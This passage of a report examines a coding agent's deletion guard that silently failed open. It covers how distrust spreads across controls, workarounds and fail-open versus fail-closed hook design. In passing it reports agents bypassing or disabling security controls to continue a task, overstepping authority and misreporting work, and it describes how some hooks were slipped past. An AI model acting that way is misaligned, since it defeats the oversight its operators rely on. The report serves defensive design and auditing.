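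Later experiments with aircraft gauges mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form a single estimate of reliability for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids in this line of work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable.

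With two gauges, the bad aid is half the system, so some confusion between the aids is understandable. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also dropped the flying task and had the bad aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, note that distrust still spread when participants had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report a similar result with four gauges whose aids were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved performance, but how often people agreed with the aids still indicated largely system-wide trust.

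Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and made either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error made people distrust the perfect aids too. False alarms had the larger effect, both on how people responded to the perfect aids' alarms and on how far they relied on those aids when no alarm sounded.

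If operators judged every aid by the average reliability of the whole system, distrust would spread much less in a larger system. With one aid at 70% and seven at 100%, the average is 96.25%, so operators would underrate each perfect aid by less than four percentage points. Distrust still spread, so either a difference that small is enough to change behaviour, or people give a bad aid more weight than its one-eighth share.

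The programmer's guard failed by missing hazards, the kind of error that spread less distrust to the rest of the system. A repair that makes the guard block harmless commands could therefore damage trust in the other controls more than the original failure did.

### Passengers and a failed oxygen mask

Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. A control group read about the same flight without the failure. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen in the seat on a scale from −3 to +3.

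People who had read about the failure rated all five devices lower, and in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.09. The failure therefore accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis did not explain, which is different from a 9% fall in trust.

Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave a similar scenario to 392 people in the US and India and added ratings of the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The effect size was 0.213 for all ten ratings and 0.179 without the masks, so most of the effect was not about the masks. Trust in the airline's staff also fell, including trust in the chief executive. Americans reacted more strongly than Indians. In most comparisons, participants' reported feelings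 about the flight statistically accounted for all of the link between the failure and their trust. They accounted for part of it when Indian participants rated the devices.

Rice and colleagues repeated the flight scenario with 94 Americans and gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. The effect sizes were 0.37 and 0.33, but these include the device that failed, so they overstate the spread. The fall in trust varied widely between devices. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the unrelated devices, while age, gender, income and education did not predict the loss. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2016) found that distrust spread in both the aircraft and the rental car among 782 people in the US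 and India.

These surveys are larger than the gauge experiments but are weaker evidence about operators. The participants had no task and lost nothing by giving the landing gear a low score. Rating five devices in a row, straight after reading about a failure, may also have encouraged similar answers. Survey participants knew nothing about the other devices' records, whereas people in the gauge experiments could watch the good aids perform. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act as they say they would, and that their scenarios covered only false alarms. The oxygen masks in the other surveys were also a false alarm, so the survey results may overstate how far distrust spreads after a silent failure.

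### What keeps distrust from spreading

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would judge parts of a system separately if they seemed like separate characters. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had four, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in all four rooms for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it was only 60% reliable in the living room.

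| Average trust (0 to 100) | One voice: before → after | Four voices: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the other rooms also changed, but it rose. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because one part's failures affected the ratings of the others. However, this is the opposite of distrust spreading, and it may be a contrast effect, in which a good part looks better next to a bad one. The students may also have been learning that the other rooms worked, since they started with surprisingly low trust in automation that was perfect.

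The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. The assistant also announced each failure, so students always knew which room it was in. After a silent failure, operators may have to find out for themselves which control failed, and until they do, they have reason to doubt every control that could have failed.

Other ways of separating the parts have worked less well. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which distrust spread between four drones even though they differed in colour, size and wing shape. They describe another by Walliser and others in which feedback on each part stopped people from trusting all the parts equally, but the bad part still lowered trust in the good ones. Lopez and colleagues suggest that time pressure and difficult second tasks may push people towards system-wide trust. They also note that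 participants in most of these studies had little experience with the system, and that three studies that ran over several days were among the few to find component-specific trust.

Whether distrust spreads also depends on how alike the parts seem. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people and finds that people generalise from one failed algorithm to another more than from one failed human to another. They generalise less when they believe the algorithms differ. In one study, people read that an algorithm in Michigan had miscalculated unemployment benefits, then rated how likely an algorithm in Arkansas was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.28 on a seven-point scale, but 4.64 among those who also read that different contractors train these algorithms and that the algorithms have little in common. Everyone read about a failure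 before giving ratings, so the study does not show how much of the 5.28 came from the Michigan case.

Distrust can also be limited to one part of a system's work. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports experiments in which an AI was sometimes confident but wrong. As few as five such errors reduced trust over many later interactions, but when the errors affected only one type of input, users lowered their trust for that type.

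### Spread is smaller than collapse

Trust has collapsed when operators trust every control about as little as the failed one and stop relying on the system. If distrust has only spread, the working controls lose some trust, but less than the failed one. Lopez and colleagues describe this as the usual result of the gauge experiments and call it a "pull down".

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) provides the closest figures for AI. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The misdeed raised the chatbot's score for immoral tendencies from 2.63 to 4.53 on a seven-point scale, and the score for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. The increase for the group was about 63% of the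 increase for the individual chatbot. A second experiment found that one AI assistant's misdeed also affected ratings of AIs in general, while a human assistant's misdeed did not affect ratings of humans in general.

A spread of 63% is large, but Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements of a deliberate act, not trust in a control. In Lopez and colleagues' four-voice group, trust in the unreliable room fell by 21 points, while trust in the others fell by about 3 on average, which was not significant. Winter and colleagues' survey comes closest to showing a collapse, because trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks, but the participants were not operating anything.

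People may also keep using automation they have limited confidence in. *Understanding Is Key* surveyed railway signallers about ARS, a system that sets routes for trains automatically. Their average trust in it was neutral. They agreed that ARS works well when trains run normally and strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption, but they had not fully disabled it. The study suggests that they may use ARS in situations where they trust it and take over in others. This finding concerns different situations rather than different components of a system.

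To tell spread from collapse, an organisation can compare the failed control with the others in its own records. Useful measures include how often people open the monitor's log when it has raised no alerts, and how often they do a task by hand when the agent could do it. If these rise for every control and stay high after people have tested the working ones, distrust has probably spread too far.

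### Several guardrails from one vendor on one screen

None of these experiments involved a failed guardrail alongside working ones, so any prediction about the programmer is an inference. Zhang and colleagues' privacy experiment comes closest, but it measured trust in the agent that had leaked the information, not in its other controls.

Some distrust of one control is likely to spread to the others when the same company makes the guard, the prompts, the sandbox and the monitor, and all of them report in the same terminal window. The controls look alike, and the programmer may think of them all as "the safety features". A busy programmer also has little time to work out which one is at fault.

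The sandbox and the monitor are also more vulnerable to distrust because they usually give no visible sign that they are working. In the gauge experiments, distrust spread even though people could see the good aids being right repeatedly. The programmer sees almost nothing from a working sandbox, so has little reason to trust it again after doubting it. The permission prompts may keep the programmer's trust more easily, because they appear every day and the programmer can see that they work.

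Other considerations point to a smaller effect. The guard missed hazards rather than raising false alarms, and the programmer has used the system for months rather than for an hour in a laboratory. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which studied students using an AI agent, cites research in which users of multi-purpose AI were cautious about changing their expectations from one task to another. If that also applies to guardrails, someone who has long had good experience with the prompts may keep relying on them after another control fails. A new user who finds a guard not working in the first week may react more strongly.

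The programmer will most likely look more closely at the other controls for a while but keep using the agent. Their behaviour may change less than their opinion. A programmer who can't inspect the sandbox may have to rely on it despite doubting it, as the Buncefield supervisors did with their sticking gauge.

### When wider distrust is rational

Researchers who study system-wide trust usually treat the spread of distrust as a mistake, because they made the aids in their experiments independent. Real controls often share parts, so whatever disables one may disable others, which engineers call a common-cause failure. At Buncefield, for example, anyone who knew that the gauge had stuck had good reason to distrust all three alarms that depended on it.

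A shared cause can matter even when it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sandbox has failed independently of the guard. If the two failures can't share a cause, the guard's failure leaves that chance at 1%. But if there is a 13% chance that whatever disabled the guard also disabled the sandbox, the chance that the sandbox has failed rises to about 14%. On the made-up figures used earlier, reading every command becomes worthwhile at that level, provided the sandbox protects against losses of the same size and frequency as the guard does.

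How far distrust should reach therefore depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | What else to doubt | What to doubt less |
|---|---|---|
| An update removed jq | Other scripts that need jq | Controls that don't use it |
| The coding tool stopped starting hooks | Every control that runs as a hook | A sandbox that the operating system enforces |
| The programmer wrote the path rule wrongly | Other rules the programmer wrote | Controls with no such rules |
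| The screen stopped showing alerts | Every warning that appears only there | Blocks that work even if nobody reads them |
| Nobody knows yet | Every control, until someone has tested it | Nothing |

A shared vendor is a weaker reason for doubt than a shared program, but a company that released one control that can't report its own failure may have released others like it. The airline passengers may have reasoned similarly. A passenger who knows nothing else about the aircraft could reasonably take a faulty mask system as a sign of poor maintenance, although Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to connect the oxygen masks with the flaps.

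An operator can also stop the agent without distrusting all its controls. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only while every subsystem works, so operators should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable. Similarly, the programmer might fully trust the sandbox and the monitor but pause the agent until the guard works again, because neither would stop the agent from deleting files in a folder it is allowed to reach.

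To keep distrust from spreading, designers could give each control its own name and status display, much as Lopez and colleagues gave each room its own voice. But separate names and displays could mislead operators if the controls share a hidden dependency, as the GPS receiver and the autopilot on the Royal Majesty did. Rice and colleagues recommend teaching operators which systems depend on each other. A status display could also list the programs each control needs, so that a programmer who finds jq missing can see which other controls have stopped working.

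## Spotting workarounds and lost rule-following

The programmer's employer has two rules for coding agents. Programmers must make a backup before every session, and they must never run the agent without the guard. The second rule adds about five minutes to the programmer's day because it excludes a faster tool that doesn't support hooks. From Thursday to Tuesday, the programmer followed this rule but got no protection. After the discovery, the rule still takes five minutes a day, and the programmer now has reason to doubt that it achieves anything.

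### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. The main factors were the burdens and benefits that employees experienced or expected for themselves. They argue that people follow security rules only up to a limit, called the compliance budget, beyond which compliance drops. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this work, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one and that it builds up over many tasks. The slides count mental effort, delays and having to restart work as burdens.

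For the dead guard, this predicts different changes for the two rules. The rule about the guard no longer seems to have a benefit, so the programmer is more likely to switch to the faster tool. The backup, however, has become more valuable. Using the earlier made-up figures, a programmer who puts the chance of a failed guard at 1% expects to lose three minutes a day on average, so a two-minute backup is barely worth making. At 14%, the expected loss rises to 42 minutes, and the same backup is well worth the time.

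But the programmer's willingness to follow rules is limited. A programmer who is already tired of prompts, forms and slow tools may stop making backups next, even though the backup rule is now the more useful one. An auditor should therefore look at each rule separately, since a single compliance figure could hide a rise in one and a fall in the other.

A working guard may also no longer seem useful because it has nothing to block. People may then stop following the rule even though nothing has failed.

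### Security that employees make for themselves

People who break a security rule often still care about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All 118 knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway. Security measures had blocked the main task of 53 participants and slowed down 47. Thirty-seven wrote down their passwords because they had too many.

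The employees' workarounds were mostly practical. Colleagues had taught one employee to ask senders to change a file's extension so it would get past the company's filter. Thirteen people mentioned using a colleague's login while waiting for their own, which in one case took about four months. Another employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it. Kirlappos and colleagues call such self-made measures "shadow security" and warn that they can create a false sense of security, because employees may not understand all the risks.

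Some interviewees described controls that seemed not to work. Nineteen worried about how the company managed access, and one knew of five or six people who had left their jobs but still had a password. Eight said the security concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed. Kirlappos and colleagues think this encourages employees to adapt security in their own way. That is plausible, but their counts don't show whether these employees broke more rules than the others. The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so the counts may not represent the whole workforce.

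The company did not check how its security measures affected people's work after introducing them. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that "silence does not mean security is working as the organization has specified", but managers could easily have taken a lack of complaints as good news.

### Software updates and wrong beliefs

Security updates are a control whose benefit most users never see. In *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 graduate students who used Windows 7 and had no technical training. Several had installed an update to iTunes, Apple's media player, and found that the sidebar had disappeared. One student could no longer manage an old iPod after an update and refused all later iTunes updates. Others ignored them or waited to read what people online thought.

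The students were turning down security fixes as well as new layouts. An earlier iTunes release had fixed 163 security vulnerabilities, but none of the students connected iTunes with security. Java, which other software needs in order to run, annoyed them with four updates in six weeks. Some ignored the prompts or removed Java because they didn't know what it was for. Like the programmer with a quiet guard, the students noticed the annoyance but saw no benefit.

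*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) compared what 37 Windows users, apparently the same students, believed about their updates with their computers' settings and logs. Twenty-eight had at least one misunderstanding, and 25 were at least partly wrong about the automatic update setting. Most of these errors were harmless. For example, 14 thought Windows only notified them about updates, when it also installed them.

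Two participants thought automatic updates were on when they were off, although one may have been using a different update system made for pirated copies of Windows. This is very close to a silent failure. One participant considered urgent updates important and didn't know the computer wasn't installing them.

Among the 35 people whose intentions were clear, 9 had computers that were less secure than they intended and 12 had computers that were more secure. Two of the 12 wanted automatic updates off but had them on. Automation that runs quietly saves people effort, but in this study it also protected some people against their wishes and left many unable to say whether they were protected.

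Some participants were wrong about their own behaviour too. Of the 22 who said they installed updates at a convenient time, eight usually didn't, and Windows installed the updates for them. An auditor who asks people whether they follow a rule can therefore get an honest but false answer.

### Approval habits of agent users

People can appear to follow a rule that requires them to review an agent's actions before approving them, because a click looks the same whether or not they have read the command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

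These rates don't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is hazardous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. An experiment in the August article is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was promoting in the same article, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

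The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own files were not at stake, so people may do better in real projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do review some things. Plans are easier to read than shell commands, but they also contain more to disagree with.

Experience seems to make reviewers more likely to approve AI agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied reviews of AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period. The title attributes the rise to habituation, but reviewers may also have learned which kinds of change agents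 handle well.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that new Claude Code users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. This strategy works only for problems users can see in time.

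Giving up on approval prompts can cause losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

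### Babysitting and home-made guards

Other users respond to unreliable agents by supervising them more closely. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by a user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions and says this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The researchers used 163,487 Reddit posts to sort agent failures into 23 kinds, then asked 73 experienced users to rate some of these kinds.

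One kind of failure was an agent bypassing or disabling a security control to continue its task. Participants rated this as more serious than most other failures and said it would make them less willing to delegate again. Five of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds of failure, people expected the more serious ones to be harder to notice.

However, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to a risk described to them than to one they have experienced. The difference may also have a simpler explanation, because the study recruited frequent users of agents and so would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure.

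The longer-term change these users mentioned most often was giving the agent new instructions (36% of the remedies). They tended to suggest tighter permissions for agents that overstepped their authority, and checking the work by hand for agents that misreported it. One participant now reads every change before saving it to the project's history instead of trusting the agent's summary. So discovering a failure can lead people to add safety steps, although nothing forces the agent to follow a new instruction.

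Some users write their own guards. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 agent failures in a personal project, nearly all from a six-week period. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed 38 with executable code, such as hooks and automatic checks, and 23 with written rules, and corrected only the affected file or record in the other 57. Out-of-date documentation and wrong facts accounted for 68 of the failures, and only six were destructive or risky actions. The record therefore shows how a careful user builds up protection, but offers little evidence of how people react when a control fails.

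The home-made guard was useful but would have left anyone who relied on it partly unprotected. It blocked 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders, and all four attempts to overwrite the history of a shared project. It also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a dangerous `git` command when other options came before the part it checked for.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote themselves blocked less of the agent's overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

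### Whether silent failure is the cause

These studies don't establish that failed controls make people stop following rules, because none of them isolated that effect. To do so, researchers would need two groups that find the same rule equally hard to follow, and would have to let only one group discover that the control had not been working. They could then compare how well each group followed the rule.

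| Evidence | What people had experienced | What it shows about silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kirlappos and colleagues | Security that blocked or slowed their work, and some controls that seemed badly run | Little, because most workarounds had other causes |
| Vaniea and colleagues | Updates that visibly changed or broke something | Nothing directly, because users saw the problem at once |
| Wash and colleagues | Two people's automatic updates were off without their knowledge | What the hidden state looks like, but not what people do after discovery |
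| Anthropic's testers | Dozens of harmless prompts | Nothing, because no control had failed |
| Mittal and colleagues | Five people had seen an agent bypass a control | A possible effect on willingness to delegate, but not on rule-following |

The evidence for friction as a cause is much stronger. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employee interviews, identifies the perceived conflict between security and productive work as the key driver of non-compliance. Security Management's *7 Red Flags that Equipment Safety Is Compromised* gives an example from a test facility, where the safety system shut down the whole operation every time someone loaded test material. Restoring the right temperature took a long time, so operators had a reason to bypass a system that worked as designed. The article also lists false alarms as a cause. In experiments, they made people slower to act on correct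 alarms.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure, trust and the importance of the task all affected how closely people looked at an agent's requests. They warn that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired rather than satisfied.

A workaround can also cause a control to fail silently. A programmer frustrated by false blocks might switch the guard off for one urgent job and forget to turn it back on. An auditor who later found the guard off and the rule broken might conclude that the programmer had given up on a guard that didn't work. According to Security Management, temporary workarounds almost always become permanent, and the bypass switches at one facility were still on after a fire.

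A guard that fails open no longer blocks anything, so people have less reason to work around it while the failure is hidden. Workarounds may therefore become rarer just when the guard has stopped protecting people. Once people discover the failure, there is good reason, based on the compliance budget, to expect them to put less effort into following rules about that guard, but this remains a prediction. The best-documented workarounds to a faulty control come from Buncefield, where the supervisors knew that the gauge stuck.

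### What an auditor can measure

Each of the following signs can point to a rule that people have stopped following, and each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to measure it | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast approvals | Time between prompt and click, separately for routine and risky commands | People approve without reading | The commands are routine, or the person has already read the plan |
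| Disabled checks | Settings on each computer, with the date of each change | People have given up on the control | The agent runs in a disposable environment, or the check is obsolete |
| Broad permission rules | Rules that allow any shell command or any Python program | Prompts have become a nuisance | The agent runs the same tests hundreds of times a day |
| Private scripts | Hooks and wrappers that are not in the team's shared code | The official guard seems not to work | Someone has found a gap and closed it |
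| Shared logins and private copies | Access logs and file transfers | The official route is too slow | A manager asked someone to cover for an absent colleague |
| A drop in overrides or complaints | Weekly counts, next to the number of blocks | The guard is dead, or people have stopped using it | Someone has fixed a rule that caused false alarms |

The most useful way to analyze approval time is to compare one person's routine approvals with their risky ones. Someone who approves a file listing in a second may be working efficiently, but if they approve a deletion outside the project folder just as quickly, they probably aren't reading the prompts. Auto mode has been the default in Claude Code on several plans since August 2026, so many users now see few prompts and there may be few approvals to time.

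Disabled checks and broad permission rules are so common that an auditor can infer little about a person from finding one. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Auto mode ignores the broadest permission rules, but they apply again once the user leaves it, so an auditor should still list them.

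A missing check may also no longer be needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on a newer model, which completed four of the tasks. In three of those four, the failure did not recur even without the fix. Three runs per condition are too few to prove that the fixes were unnecessary, but the results make it reasonable to consider removing an old rule.

A private script may show exactly where the official guard is inadequate, so it is worth reading before anyone deletes it. Its owner will explain it more readily if they won't be punished for doing so. At the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, the head of information security had assured employees that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said.

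Dates help separate the possible causes. If the programmer's team started disabling checks in the week after it learned that the guard had failed, while a team with the same deadlines and a working guard did not, the failure is a likely cause. If both teams started in the same week, the auditor should look for something they share, such as a release date or an update that made the prompts more frequent. If the checks were already off before the guard failed, the workaround may have caused the failure.

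## Choosing what a guardrail does when it breaks and how it says so

A control that breaks can fail open, as the programmer's guard did, or fail closed. A middle option is reduced operation, in which work continues without the riskiest actions or with a weaker check replacing the broken one. If the guard breaks, the coding tool could let the agent run every command (open), no commands (closed), or only commands that don't delete anything (reduced).

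Failing open makes sense when a short gap in protection does little harm and a stoppage would be expensive, or when stopping is itself dangerous, as with an electric lock on a fire exit. Failing closed makes sense when nobody can undo the harm. People also notice this kind of failure quickly because their work stops. Reduced operation can do less damage overall than either, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are too risky, and the part that enforces the restriction must not depend on the broken guardrail.

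### Why browsers gave up on a check that failed open

Secure websites identify themselves with certificates, which are signed files that tie an encryption key to the site's name. If someone may have stolen the key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires. Browsers used to check for revocation by querying the issuer's server as they connected, through a system called OCSP, but sometimes they got no response. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, calls rejecting the certificate in that case "hard-fail" (failing closed) and accepting it "soft-fail" (failing open).

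Every browser soft-failed, for understandable reasons. Some requests to the issuers' servers failed at random. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often blocked those servers until the guest logged in, even though the login page itself had a certificate to check. If browsers had required an answer, an attacker could have taken down many websites by overloading one issuer's server.

But to use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection, and can then usually block the revocation check too. The browser gets no answer and accepts the certificate. ImperialViolet's earlier post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

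A control that fails open is therefore weakest when whatever causes the hazard can also break the control. Failing open does less damage when the two are unrelated, as in Langley's example of a signed program that arrives by email. A check that fails open still helps there, because the attacker would have to intercept the victim's traffic to block the check, as well as send the email.

A guardrail can have the same weakness without any attacker. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user describes a hook that should have blocked `git push`, the command that uploads code to a shared project. The hook included the forbidden command in its reply. Apparently, characters such as quotation marks could make that reply unreadable, and Cursor then let the command through. So the hook was most likely to fail when blocking a command. Cursor acknowledged in the thread that failing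 open is the wrong default for security hooks. The user worked around the problem by building the reply with jq, the same program whose disappearance disabled the programmer's guard.

Browsers have since avoided much of the problem by no longer relying on an answer from a distant server. Chrome downloads a list of revoked certificates. According to The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*, it generally does not make live checks, although a company can switch them on for its staff. To hide a revocation, an attacker would have to keep blocking updates from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check. But the list covers only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025).

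Firefox keeps a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It updates the list every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kB a day. Mozilla turned this on for desktop users in version 137 and planned to stop live checks for ordinary certificates in version 142. Firefox for Android followed in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). The change also removed the delay caused by live checks, which had a median of 100 milliseconds.

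The programmer could do something similar by rewriting the guard so that it needs no separately installed program. A local list can still go out of date unnoticed, so someone has to monitor its age.

### What coding tools do when a hook fails

In Claude Code, the outcome depends mainly on the hook's exit code, the number it returns when it ends. According to Anthropic's current documentation, code 0 means success, and the action goes ahead unless the hook's output blocks it. Code 2 blocks the action. After code 1 or any other number, the action goes ahead and a "hook error" notice appears in the transcript. It is easy to return 1 by mistake when trying to block an action, because Unix programs conventionally return 1 when they fail.

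Anthropic's documentation from 2025 already had this rule, but it also included a sample script that returned 1 when it couldn't read its input, which would have let the command go ahead. That hardly mattered for the sample, which only enforced a preference for certain search tools. But a user who adapted it to block deletions would have had a guard that failed open.

Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code users can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for a hook, and most failures then block the action. This setting is worth using and testing for any hook that guards against serious harm. Anthropic suggests pointing the hook at a script that doesn't exist and asking for a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should then refuse to run. The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background or when an agent is about to stop working.

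GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, has different defaults, which GitHub describes in its documentation.

| What happens to a hook that runs before an action | Claude Code by default | Claude Code with `onFailure: "block"` | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns code 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| It crashes or returns code 1 | Goes ahead, with a notice | Blocked | Blocked |
| It takes too long | Goes ahead | Blocked | Goes ahead, with a warning |
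| It returns code 0 and an unreadable reply | Goes ahead, with a notice | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| It calls a web service that doesn't answer | Goes ahead | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| It returns code 0 without having checked anything | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

"Goes ahead" in the table means the hook doesn't stop the action. The tool's ordinary permission checks still apply, so failing open can amount to reduced operation if the programmer gets a prompt. Copilot's cloud version has no such prompts, because the agent receives all its permissions in advance.

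GitHub lets actions through after a timeout because a slow hook "must not silently block" work. It does this even for hooks that administrators install as company policy. The concern is reasonable, but stopping the work and clearly explaining why would also address it while keeping the protection.

On Windows, whether a failed hook blocks the action can depend on unrelated software. If Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, a hook that fails can block the action even without `onFailure`. Once somebody installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same hook fails open.

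The last row of the table describes the programmer's guard. When jq is missing, a simple script extracts an empty command, finds no forbidden deletion in it and returns 0. Claude Code treats this as a successful check, so `onFailure` would not have saved the files. The error message about jq appears only if the user has turned on debug logging. The script has to detect the problem itself. For example, the line `command -v jq >/dev/null || exit 2` near the top would block every command that reaches the guard while jq is missing.

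Cursor has a similar setting, `failClosed`, which is off by default according to Cursor's *Hooks*. The operator in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* had switched it on, but it didn't help. A fail-closed setting covers only failures that the tool can detect, and in this case the hook presumably ran without Cursor registering a failure.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. This protects users from malicious hooks, but a programmer who corrects a guard's settings and misses the start-up warning will be working without that guard.

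### How the length of the silence changes the cost

Suppose that a team's agents would cause an average of $2,500 of damage a day without a guard, or about $104 an hour. If the guard fails closed, the agents stop, people notice at once, and the team loses $1,200 of work during the three hours it takes to repair the guard. If it fails open, the cost depends on how long the failure lasts. (All these figures are invented.)

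| | Time without a working guard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fails closed | 3 hours | $1,200 |
| Fails open, and someone notices at once | 3 hours | About $312 |
| Fails open on Friday at 18:00, repaired on Monday at 09:00 | 63 hours | About $6,600 |
| Fails open and stays silent | 30 days | $75,000 |

Failing open is cheaper only if the guardrail is fixed within about 11.5 hours of failing ($1,200 divided by $104). The repair takes three hours, so someone has to notice the failure within about eight and a half hours. A team whose agents work overnight may not notice it that soon.

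Failing open costs $104 an hour here, while failing closed costs $400. Failing closed is cheaper overall only because people notice it and end it sooner. If damage without the guard exceeded $9,600 a day, failing closed would be cheaper even if people noticed both kinds of failure immediately.

A team won't know in advance how long a particular failure will stay hidden. If it notices most failures at once but the rest stay silent for 30 days, failing closed is better on average when more than about 1.2% of failures are silent. The team would therefore need to be very confident in its alerts before choosing to fail open.

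Reduced operation could be better than either failing open or failing closed. If only deletions do damage, and blocking them loses a quarter as much work as stopping the agent, a three-hour outage costs $300, slightly less than failing open. Operators would also soon notice that something was wrong, because the agent would refuse to delete anything.

Averages can also hide the size of the worst case. Average damage of $2,500 a day might mean a single loss of about $900,000 once a year, which a small company might not survive. Such a company should have its guardrail fail closed even where failing open costs less on average.

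### Designing the signal

If the cost depends on how soon someone notices, the signal deserves as much thought as the choice between open and closed.

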